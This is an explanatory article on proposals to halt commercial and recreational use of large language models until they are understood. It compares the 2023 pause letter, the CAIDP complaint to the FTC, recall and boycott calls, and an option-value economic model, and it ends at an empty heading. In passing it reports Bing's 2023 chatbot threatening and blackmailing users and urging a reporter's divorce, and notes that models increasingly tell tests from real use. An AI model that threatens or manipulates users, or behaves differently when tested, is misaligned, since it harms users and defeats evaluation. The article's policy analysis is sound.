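# Calls to halt commercial and recreational use of large language models until they are understood

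## What a halt until understanding would mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians have argued that companies released LLMs to the public too early, because nobody can yet explain how they work. One proposed remedy is a *deployment moratorium*, a temporary halt on the commercial and recreational use of LLMs while research on them continues. Deployment means making a trained model available to people outside the team that built it. The condition for ending the halt, its *exit criterion*, is that LLMs are "understood", a word people use in at least three different senses.

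### How developers make a language model

Training starts with text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which add information from earlier tokens to the numbers for each token. If "baseball" came earlier, the numbers for "bat" may lose any information about animals. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next.

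The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. At the start they are more or less random and the predictions are useless. The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. For a text of *n* tokens, the quantity it tries to lower is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

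where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that did in fact appear. The sum would reach zero only for a model that was certain of every token and always right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field with advisers from more than 30 countries, put the duration of this stage at weeks or months and the hardware at tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

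A further round of training makes the text predictor useful. Human raters mark which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make such answers more likely. For mathematics or code, an automatic check of the result can replace the rater. Engineers then add a chat window, filters, web access and any other features the product needs.

The makers of a large language model wrote the formula, selected the text, and can print out every weight, but they lack an account of what the weights have come to compute. Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray (2023) that researchers can write down the mathematics by which models learn from data, but afterwards "we don't have the tools to understand and characterize what they are capable of". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language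 model* (2025) that it did not understand how they do most of what they do.

Large language models are hard to understand partly because of their size and partly because of how they store information. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model spreads what it has learned across many internal units, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour. Many units also respond to several unrelated concepts. Laboratories have traced small pieces of the computation, but Keller and Eisenmann judge that the explanations so far cover only a narrow subset of abilities and prompts.

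Knowing how a model is trained is also not enough to predict its abilities. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares training a larger model to buying a mystery box, because the developer can forecast the model's average prediction error quite precisely but not which particular skills it will have.

### Stopping training and stopping use

A government could halt training without halting deployment, or the other way round. A training pause stops developers from building stronger models. The open letter that Smyth signed in 2023 called for a pause of at least six months, which would have left ChatGPT running for everybody who already used it. A deployment moratorium would let developers keep building larger models as long as the public couldn't use them. It would do much more to address the fear that millions of people will act on bad advice than the fear of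 what a very capable model might do inside the laboratory, a danger that Bowman thought could arise during development, before any intentional deployment.

A halt on use would probably slow training too, though nobody knows by how much. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company with no customers would presumably find that money harder to raise. Developers also use feedback from the public to improve their models after release.

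A halt would also affect a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, puts that company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, not counting its rivals' users. CTV News reported that, by the company's count, its models reach more than two million businesses. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said that it had over 50 million subscribers and drew more than 40% of its revenue from business customers. About one user in eighteen therefore had a subscription, and the company had also begun to sell advertising. If "commercial" meant only "paid for by the user", a halt would miss most of the people it is meant to cover. A student doing homework on a free account might not count as either a commercial or a recreational user. "Commercial and recreational use" is probably best read as everything except scientific study of the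 model, so the scope of a halt would depend heavily on the exemption for research.

The exemption for research is hard to apply when a company uses its own model. Bengio and colleagues classify this as internal deployment, and note that leading developers have more capable systems in-house than they offer to the public. Studying how a model works is clearly research, but using it to do the company's accounts is commercial, even if no customer uses the model. An AI company would be tempted to label all its internal use as research, and outsiders would have few ways to check.

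A hospital trial of a chatbot is mostly not commercial use, even though the hospital may pay the developer for access and the model's answers may affect real patients. Its purpose is to find something out, and it has a written protocol, a limited number of patients who have agreed to take part, and an end date. Most supporters of a moratorium would presumably allow it. If the hospital keeps the chatbot running after the trial ends, that is ordinary use.

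A companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, is clearly recreational use. Its operator may well study the conversations, and could even publish good papers about loneliness. If such research were enough for an exemption, every product would qualify. A workable rule has to depend on whether the use would stop if the study stopped. The hospital trial passes that test, but the companion chatbot and the accountants fail it.

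A halt would be hardest to apply to models that people run at home. Some developers publish *open weights*, files that anyone can download. A moratorium could forbid developers to publish more weights, but it could not recall the existing copies, and no company could cut off a recreational user who writes fantasy stories with one. A ban on publication would also hurt the research that the moratorium is meant to protect, since open weights may allow more scientists to study highly capable models. Supporters have to weigh limits on recreational use against access for research.

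### Three readings of "understood"

How long the halt lasts depends on what counts as understanding. Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a parent asks it how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old.

The most demanding reading requires a causal account of the model's internals. Researchers would have to show which internal steps led from the child's weight and the strength of the syrup to the dose, and confirm this by altering a step and seeing the answer change. Keller and Eisenmann borrow a scheme from David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system such as the brain covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material that carries it out. Engineers know the hardware of an LLM completely. They can also write out its procedure as a series of matrix multiplications, but this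 does not tell them which multiplications amount to looking up a dose, or whether any do. No developer could meet this standard today for a general medical chatbot. In 2025 Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to interpret its tracings for prompts of a few dozen words, and the tracings captured only a fraction of the computation.

On a looser reading, understanding a model means being able to predict its behaviour reliably in new situations, even without knowing how it works inside. The company would have to predict how the chatbot will answer parents who write in Tagalog, mistype the child's weight or mention a dose that an aunt recommended, including in cases that testers never tried. Good benchmark scores are poor evidence that it can. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than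 300,000 real interactions. In another study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any prediction based on tests alone.

On the remaining reading, a model is "understood" when there is enough evidence to bound the harm. The company need not know why the chatbot errs, provided it can show that serious errors are rarer than some limit. If the true rate of serious injury per conversation is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 300,000 conversations without a serious injury would therefore support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 100,000.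 That may well be good enough for one hospital. But if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had one such conversation a week, the same bound would allow up to 12,000 injuries every week. A service with more users would have to show a lower rate of injury, so mass use would be much harder to license on this basis than a local service.

The rule also assumes that later conversations resemble the ones in the trial. A new version of the model or a release to a different public breaks that assumption. To defend the assumption, the company needs some of the predictive understanding it had hoped to do without. A causal account, however, does not guarantee a low rate of harm, because the chatbot might keep mixing up two strengths of syrup even after researchers work out exactly why it does so.

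People who want more caution do not always distinguish these readings. Smyth's complaint to Murray, that nobody can characterise what the models are capable of, is about prediction. But the precedents Smyth then cited, safety tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs, mainly bound harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, LLMs currently do not meet even that standard, because computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds.

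### The argument in premises

The case for a moratorium runs as follows.

1. Nobody yet understands LLMs.
2. A technology that nobody understands may do serious harm.
3. Harm on a mass scale is hard to undo.
4. Research can proceed without mass use.
5. So mass use should wait until researchers understand the models.

Formal theory and experiments bear on premise 1. Theory can show whether certain guarantees are possible, and experiments show how much of a model's behaviour researchers have explained. Hardly anyone, including developers, disputes the premise on the causal reading. If the standard is bounded harm, supporters have to argue the premise separately for each use, because a model that sorts a shop's email might have an adequate record while one that advises on drug doses has none.

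The evidence for premise 2 comes from observing models in use and from laboratory tests of how they misbehave. The word "may" makes the premise easy to accept but not very informative. Not understanding a mechanism doesn't injure anyone by itself, but it removes one way of ruling injuries out. Supporters need some evidence of how likely and how severe the harm is. Sameer Singh, a colleague of Smyth's who researches how to interpret language models, told Murray of a more specific worry, that the models perform well enough for people to deploy them in critical applications but are less reliable than they seem. Singh had declined to sign the 2023 letter, mainly because it did not focus enough on such concrete dangers.

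Premise 3 draws on the history of earlier technologies, especially fossil fuels. It looks weak for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can switch the model off, but ending dependence on it is harder. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can affect all of them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that repairs after deployment disrupt operations. For models with open weights, the premise is close to fact, since nobody can withdraw the files.

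The history of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, counts against premise 4. The model had been in wide public use for several months before anyone discovered that it did better on hard problems if told to write out its reasoning. Bowman concluded that no known test could rule out such surprises before release. Bengio and colleagues likewise hold that judging a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments. Supporters can answer that Bowman's references for the discovery are largely research papers, and that a few thousand scientists with access might have found it just as fast. That is plausible, but the GPT-3 case can't show whether it is true, because scientists and the public had the model at the same time. Drug licensing is also relevant, because regulators learn a good deal from trials on limited numbers of patients.

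The conclusion also requires that people gain more from waiting than they lose, so someone can accept all four premises and still reject it. LLMs already do useful work in medicine, science and education, and a halt would stop most of it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. Records of the benefits and harms of LLM use help to weigh these risks, as does the economics of *option value*, the gain from delaying an irreversible decision until more is known. Places that have blocked access to LLMs provide evidence on whether a halt could be enforced. The criterion for ending the halt matters just as much. If the halt is to last until somebody has a causal account of the models, nobody can say whether that means five years or fifty, and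 opponents could fairly treat it as a ban.

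## The proposals, and what each would stop

The call to halt "commercial and recreational" use of LLMs until scientists understand them is a position assembled from several texts, most of them from the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. No prominent proposal makes it explicitly. Some writers wanted chatbots off the market but would have accepted proof that they were safe, without an explanation of how they worked. Others complained that nobody understood the models but asked only for a pause in training. The closest wording is in *Feral AI Moratorium*, a web page that calls for industry, governments and universities to agree on a moratorium, then develop guidelines and certification for releasing AI into products and for "public/commercial use". This proposal would require products to be certified but would not require anyone to explain how they work.

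### Taking chatbots off the market

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within about a week it had produced threats of harm and blackmail against users, and messages to a *New York Times* reporter declaring love and urging divorce. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of LLMs, pointed out that similar incidents had occurred months before the launch. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it produced racist abuse. By 2023 Microsoft was in a race with Google, and Rempel Garner and Marcus thought both companies were releasing systems without proper vetting.

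They considered leaving the companies alone or shutting down AI research altogether, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed. They settled instead on a pause that would stop large-scale deployment, such as the rapid release of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of customers, but let researchers go on working under ethical rules. Public authorities would then judge major new applications on evidence of their safety. They modeled this on drug licensing, in which a company moves from small trials to larger ones only when the regulator has seen enough evidence.

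The article gives two different conditions for ending the pause. At one point it says the pause should last until "an effective framework that ensures AI safety" exists, and at the end, until people can be assured that the new technologies are safe. A parliament could set up a framework in a year or two, but assurance about a particular chatbot might take much longer, or never arrive. Rempel Garner and Marcus cite the world's poor understanding of the technology as a reason for caution, but either condition would allow a chatbot to reach the public with its internals unexplained, provided that the authority was satisfied about the harm. Most of their wording concerns new products, so it is unclear what would happen to those already in use. They also doubt that most governments have the knowledge or the speed to keep up with AI, which makes it hard to see who would staff the authorities.

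Two months later Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, gave a reason much closer to the argument from ignorance. Leike asked whether people could pause and think before building LLMs into every part of the economy, because the technology was immature and "we don't understand how it works" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Leike was worried about correlated failure, in which one flaw affects every firm that uses the same model. People who don't know how the model works have little chance of spotting such a flaw in advance.

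Sameer Singh had a similar worry, telling Murray that adoption was growing faster than researchers could analyse the models. Neither of them proposed a rule. Leike's remark includes no exemptions, enforcer or condition for ending a halt. It concerns businesses that build LLMs into their operations, and would hardly apply to recreational uses such as asking a chatbot for limericks.

Hilary Sutcliffe, an adviser to the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, made the most far-reaching proposal. Sutcliffe argued in *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (2023) that ChatGPT, its Google rival Bard and similar products were faulty and should be taken off the market at once. Sutcliffe therefore called this a "product recall" rather than a "moratorium" or "ban". The recall would cover products already in use, whether paid or free, but research would continue.

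Sutcliffe compared this request with two car recalls to show that it was modest. Toyota recalled 8.1 million cars, at a cost of $3.2 billion, because accelerator pedals were catching in the floor mats. Volkswagen recalled 11 million for cheating on emissions, at an estimated cost of $18 billion including legal bills. A recall of LLMs, by contrast, would only require three companies to take down software that was earning them nothing. That part of the argument is weaker now, because millions of subscribers and businesses pay for LLMs, and many of them would have to rearrange their work.

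Another difficulty with the comparison to cars is that Toyota knew which part was at fault and could replace it. LLM designers, according to Sutcliffe, don't know how the software learns what it learns, how to stop it, or what harm may follow. They would therefore have no repair to offer, and a recall could last a very long time. To end it, the companies would have to prove to regulators and to society that they can build safe software with guardrails against mass harm. A global coalition of civil society groups, citizens, academics, politicians, regulators and businesses would also have to agree on which trade-offs are acceptable. Sutcliffe does not explain how the coalition would settle a disagreement, and a member who wanted the products gone for good would have an incentive to prolong the talks.

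*Why ChatGPT and other deep learning models should be banned*, a column in the student newspaper The Saratoga Falcon, calls on countries to withdraw public models until they have written strict rules. It also argues, as the better-known texts do not, that research would improve because scientists would no longer work on corporate projects that hide their findings from competitors. That would strengthen the premise that research can proceed without mass use. But someone other than customers would have to pay for the computers, and the column's author doesn't say who.

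### The letter that left ChatGPT running

Smyth signed the open letter that proposed the "pause in the research" Sutcliffe dismissed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they would not agree quickly, governments were to impose it. By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures.

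The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause only on training, although it complained that developers were racing to build and deploy "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". A week later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. The letter itself describes a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the benefits of the models it has. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped with the drafting, interpreted the pause a little more broadly. In the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, he spoke of pausing the "development and release" of stronger models, which would also have kept a finished but unreleased model in the laboratory.

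Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, under independent audit, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists interpretability, along with accuracy and robustness, among the qualities that research should improve, but it does not make interpretability a condition for resuming training.

Marcus signed the letter and explained that he supported its spirit, which was to proceed with caution until "we get a better handle on the risks and benefits". He had therefore favoured a halt on wide release in February and a halt on training in March, which are compatible but address different dangers.

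Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the pause a terrible idea. According to Fortune (2023), he pointed to new applications in education, healthcare and food that were already helping people. He argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that having them pause emerging technologies they do not understand would be anti-competitive, set a terrible precedent and be awful innovation policy. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, Ng wrote that ChatGPT was valuable to hundreds of millions of people and that warnings about runaway AI rested on unlikely scenarios. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the pause in a conversation with Ng (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*).

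Ng's point about benefits is a stronger objection to a deployment moratorium than to the institute's letter, which he was criticizing. The letter would have let a teacher keep using ChatGPT to prepare lessons, losing only whatever a stronger model might have added, while a deployment moratorium would take ChatGPT away. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* says that even a delay in training would harm education and access to legal services, and that large systems will also bring benefits nobody can foresee. A halt on use would harm education and access to legal services immediately.

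A halt on use would probably be easier to enforce than a halt on training. A company can train a model in a data centre without the public noticing, but it can't run a chatbot for millions of customers in secret. An inspector can check whether a service is open by trying to log in. Ng is right that a government would have to give the order, and any such order would still be hard to enforce against people running open-weight models themselves.

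Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, attacked the letter for nearly the opposite reason. Fortune reported that she thought its authors were feeding the hype around AI while claiming to warn of its dangers. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), she argued for more attention to the harm the technology was already causing and less to minds that might one day outsmart humanity.

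A halt on use would meet that objection better than the letter did, since the present harms come from systems in use. That doesn't mean Bender supports one. Her complaint also raises a problem for people who argue for a moratorium because LLMs are poorly understood, since talk of inscrutable digital minds can make a product sound more impressive than it is. The institute replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and other present harms, and that the two concerns were compatible. That is a fair answer about its motives, but the pause it proposed would still have done little about those harms.

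The developers did not pause, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter may still have led governments to act sooner.

### One company and one regulator

One of the signatories, Marc Rotenberg, led the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research organisation in Washington. On 30 March 2023, CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial deployment of its GPT models (*In the Matter of OpenAI*, 2023).

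CAIDP relied on a law that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. CAIDP drew much of its evidence from OpenAI's documents, in which the company reported that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes and described its safety measures as limited and brittle. CAIDP argued that no company in any other market could sell a product with so many known risks and then disclaim responsibility for them.

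CAIDP's proposal sets out the most detailed conditions for lifting a halt of any proposal from 2023. Before any further deployment, OpenAI would have to obtain an independent assessment of its GPT products and comply with the FTC's guidance on AI. Assessment would continue throughout each product's life, and the public would have a place to report incidents. CAIDP also wanted the FTC to begin writing baseline standards for all generative AI, which produces content such as text and pictures.

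CAIDP's proposal comes closer than any of the others to a legal duty to understand the model, because it refers to FTC guidance. In 2020 an FTC official wrote that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and CAIDP maintained that GPT-4 was none of these. If OpenAI had to comply with the guidance before releasing anything further, it would have to make the model explainable.

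CAIDP summarised the duty as explaining the basis of AI decisions to consumers, which leaves open how much explanation it would require. A bank that refuses a loan can do this by listing the factors that counted against the applicant. The equivalent for a chatbot that has written a wedding speech is harder to identify, and a full causal account of the weights would go well beyond what any bank customer receives.

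CAIDP's complaint also quotes Bender's 2021 paper on the risk that developers assemble training datasets too large to document afterwards, so that nobody can tell what is in them. OpenAI could reduce that ignorance by keeping records, without a scientific breakthrough. The complaint also cites a 2016 FTC report on Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated the number of flu cases from internet searches and became highly inaccurate over time. The report quotes a newspaper columnist's explanation that people who have no idea what lies behind a correlation have no idea what might make it break down. This is an argument for the predictive kind of understanding, and it applies to LLMs at least as well as to flu.

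The scope of the halt is less clear than its conditions. CAIDP announced the complaint in a press release with a headline about suspending sales of large language models, including GPT-4, which suggests withdrawing existing products. The Future of Life Institute described the same complaint in its FAQs as an attempt to stop new GPT releases. The complaint's phrase "further commercial deployment" fits either reading. The halt would have applied to free use too, because CAIDP listed ChatGPT among the products that OpenAI had released for commercial use. But CAIDP requested an immediate halt only for OpenAI, so customers could have moved to a rival whose models were no better understood.

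The FTC opened the investigation CAIDP wanted but ordered no halt, and ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout. CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July 2023, and within days *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (Logan, 2023) reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a formal demand for information. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) described the subject as the scraping of public data and the publication of false information, which are questions of legality and accuracy. In October 2024 another campaign group, EPIC (2024), filed its own complaint against OpenAI, also asking for an investigation.

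Federal policy has since moved away from CAIDP's position. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) traces the change to a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review or withdraw measures that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against a company whose tool generated product reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation (Alston & Bird, *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*). Florida has now taken up a similar legal theory. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged unfair and deceptive practices, and on 28 September asked for a temporary injunction concerning ChatGPT, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

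### Bans and boycotts since 2025

By 2025 the most prominent campaigns had turned to *superintelligence*, AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. That October, campaigners published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Requiring scientific consensus about control is fairly close to requiring understanding, but the prohibition would not stop the use of today's chatbots.

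In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar went further with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because the ban would be permanent, it would stay in place even if researchers fully understood how such a system works.

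Marcus opposed the bill for that reason among others. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepted that the world might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment. Six days later he published *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), the recent text that comes closest to proposing a deployment moratorium. He called for a halt to "building (or at least deploying)" AI that people cannot trust, and to connecting it to the internet. Because he had lost faith in the US government, he leaned towards a public boycott as a last resort.

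Marcus argued for the pause because LLMs are often spectacularly right and then unpredictably and bafflingly wrong, and people are giving them more and more power to act. He is worried about their unreliability rather than their cleverness, so he wants the pause to last until developers can ensure that LLMs are reliable and trustworthy. He considers extinction unlikely and did not base his case on it, although he quoted an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade at more than 10%. He expects smaller catastrophes, such as engineered diseases, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on infrastructure.

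Marcus's technical remedy is to find a way to make LLMs reliable or else return to *deterministic* AI, which always gives the same output for the same input. His examples of safer systems are search engines and route planners, which have never broken out of a test environment on their own. But determinism doesn't make a system reliable. A developer could make an LLM close to deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next token, but if it gave a wrong dose of paracetamol, it would then give the same wrong dose every time. Repeatable errors are easier to find and study, but determinism doesn't explain why they occur.

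Unlike the other proposals, a boycott needs no official approval, so it is easy to begin. But it doesn't stop people who don't join from using the models. Each participant decides when the laboratories have, as Marcus puts it, got their house in order, and participants may judge that by different standards. To the objection that China would carry on regardless, Marcus answers that it is time to make a deal with China. Such a deal would require government action, which the boycott was supposed to make unnecessary.

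The companies' leaders have asked for something narrower. Barrett reported that on the day Sanders presented the bill, technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" in November 2026. He wants to slow the development of stronger models but would leave existing products on sale.

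Other campaigners would stop existing products for reasons unrelated to opacity. In "Unlawful by Design" (May 2026), Amnesty International calls for a ban because of how companies collect data. Explaining a model fully would not meet that objection if the company had no right to the data, and a company that had broken no law could still sell a model that nobody understands. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) treats companion chatbots as a threat to public health, especially that of children. A measure of this kind would stop one class of product on evidence about its users, but companies could still use the same underlying model to summarise contracts.

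### What would end a halt

Safety is by far the most common condition for ending a halt, and the reports that discuss understanding usually treat understanding separately. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024), for example, recommends that nobody release a generative AI system until it is "proven safe and effective" for its intended use, which amounts to a standing moratorium on deploying any new product. It also observes that designers often don't know precisely why their systems act as they do, and urges the industry to work harder on interpretability. A company could meet the release condition without making any progress on interpretability.

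There are good reasons to separate safety from understanding. Most of these writers want to prevent injuries and value understanding mainly as a means to that end. An official can also check a rate of injury more easily than a theory of what billions of weights are computing. But the proposals that rely on safety seldom specify how safe a product must be. "Proven", "assured" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" could each mean one serious injury in a thousand conversations or one in a billion. CAIDP at least named an assessment that somebody could carry out, though it did not set a passing score.

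Critics of the 2023 letter argued that a pause without a clear end only postpones the question. According to T-invariant's *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, everybody agrees that LLMs are opaque and unreliable, but stopping work would not solve these problems, because nobody can discover the properties of stronger models through general reasoning alone. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause, and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy without experiments to refute them.

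The Future of Life Institute had raised a version of this objection in its own FAQs, asking what anybody could expect to achieve in six months. It conceded that the necessary reforms would take longer, but hoped that companies caught in a race would use the time to coordinate and that the demand for a pause would build political will. This is a reasonable defence of a pause as a tactic, but the six months were never a real exit criterion, since the institute did not expect the work to be finished by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, concluded that the pause should be indefinite, because solving alignment might itself take decades.

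Supporters of a deployment moratorium have a better reply to the charge that research would stall. Their proposal lets scientists keep the models and run any experiments they like, including on new and stronger ones, so experiments could still show which ideas are false. Scientists would lose the evidence from mass use, and probably some of the money. Supporters have no better answer than the institute had to the charge that a halt would only cause delay. If a halt is to end when the models are "understood", somebody needs to specify which models, which behaviour and what degree of understanding, and nobody has yet published such a specification. The closest is the single word "explainable" in a list from CAIDP.

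The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | Exit criterion | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rempel Garner and Marcus, February 2023 | Wide public release of risky new AI | Controlled research and small trials | A framework that ensures safety | Governments, through new authorities |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | Existing products and most research | At least six months, with audited safety protocols | Developers and outside experts, or governments if developers refuse |
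| CAIDP, March 2023 | Further commercial deployment of GPT models | Research, and rivals' products | Independent assessment and compliance with FTC guidance, including "explainable" | The FTC |
| Sutcliffe, April 2023 | All public LLM products, including existing ones | Research | Proof of safety and agreement on trade-offs | Regulators and a global coalition |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Development of superintelligence | Use of weaker systems | None, as the ban is permanent | Congress and a new federal department |
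| Marcus, September 2026 | Building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust | Deterministic AI such as route planners | Reliability and trustworthiness | Each customer, unless governments act |

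## What economic theory says about waiting to learn

For half a century, economists have studied how to make irreversible decisions when better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether a government should develop wild land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but it can't get the valley back after building the dam. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will approve irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk.

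Averages are misleading because only a planner who waits to build can act on what is learned in the meantime. That advantage gives waiting an *option value*, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls "quasi-option value" and equates with the value of the information gained by waiting. A five-year halt would therefore have no option value if researchers learned nothing more about LLMs during it, though it might still be worthwhile if present evidence showed that LLMs did more harm than good.

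### A worked example

Suppose that a government has to decide whether to allow a new chatbot. Use brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.12 it also causes a harm of 100, which nobody can avert once use has begun. If later benefits count as much as earlier ones, using the chatbot now is worth

$$10 + 10 - 0.12 \times 100 = 8$$

If the government waits one period, it loses the first period's benefit of 10. Suppose researchers use that time to find out for certain whether the chatbot is dangerous. With probability 0.88 it is safe, and the government allows it for the remaining period. Otherwise it never reaches the public. Waiting is worth 0.88 × 10 = 8.8, slightly more than using the chatbot at once, even though the chatbot is probably safe and immediate use would on average do more good than harm.

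That advantage is fragile. Suppose the research gives an answer only with probability *q*. Without an answer, the government faces one remaining period with a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 12, so it keeps the chatbot off the market and gains nothing. Waiting is then worth 8.8*q*, which beats 8 only if *q* is above about 0.91. The required *q* changes quickly with the probability of harm:

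| Probability of harm | Using now | Waiting, if an answer is certain | Chance of an answer at which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | None, as waiting always loses |
| 0.12 | 8 | 8.8 | Above 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 8.5 | Above 0.59 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 8.2 | Above 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 8 | Any chance at all |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% should therefore reject a halt no matter how good the research is, while someone who puts it at 20% should accept one even if the research has only a small chance of finding an answer. Nobody can estimate the danger of an LLM precisely enough to tell 10% from 20%, so reasonable people can agree about everything else and still disagree about a halt.

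The result also depends on the harm being unavoidable once use has begun. If use reveals the danger in time to stop, the government collects 10 in the first period and, with probability 0.88, another 10 in the second. Using now is then worth 18.8, compared with 8.8 for waiting. Most real cases probably lie in between. If *h* units of harm occur before anyone can stop the chatbot, using it now is worth 18.8 − 0.12*h*. Waiting for a certain answer is better only if *h* is more than about 83, which is about five-sixths of the total harm.

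Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that "irreversibility" is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For a halt, the reasoning above suggests defining it as the share of total harm that can no longer be prevented when somebody notices the harm. That share may be small for a chatbot on a company's own servers and close to the whole for a model with open weights.

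People who want a halt often stress how much researchers could learn during one, but their case can be weak even if they are right about that. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. In the example above, certain knowledge is worth 8.8 to a government that is waiting anyway, since it would gain nothing without that knowledge, but waiting is worth only 0.8 more than immediate use.

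The government could also run a limited pilot and commit only if it goes well, a third option that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Suppose that 1% of the public uses the chatbot in the first period, and that both benefit and harm shrink in proportion. The pilot then brings a benefit of 0.1 and an expected harm of 0.12. If it reveals the truth for certain, the later gain is again 8.8, and the total is 8.78, almost exactly the value of waiting for a perfect answer from the laboratory. A pilot can therefore replace a halt with very little loss of value if it provides as much information. Whether a 1% pilot would do so depends on the nature of the harm, about which economists' models make quite different assumptions.

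*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from the literature on business investment that a delay counts as an option only if there is a meaningful later decision about whether to go ahead. A moratorium without an exit criterion doesn't meet this condition, because a government that never makes that decision gains nothing from what it learns.

### Does the prospect of knowledge justify caution now?

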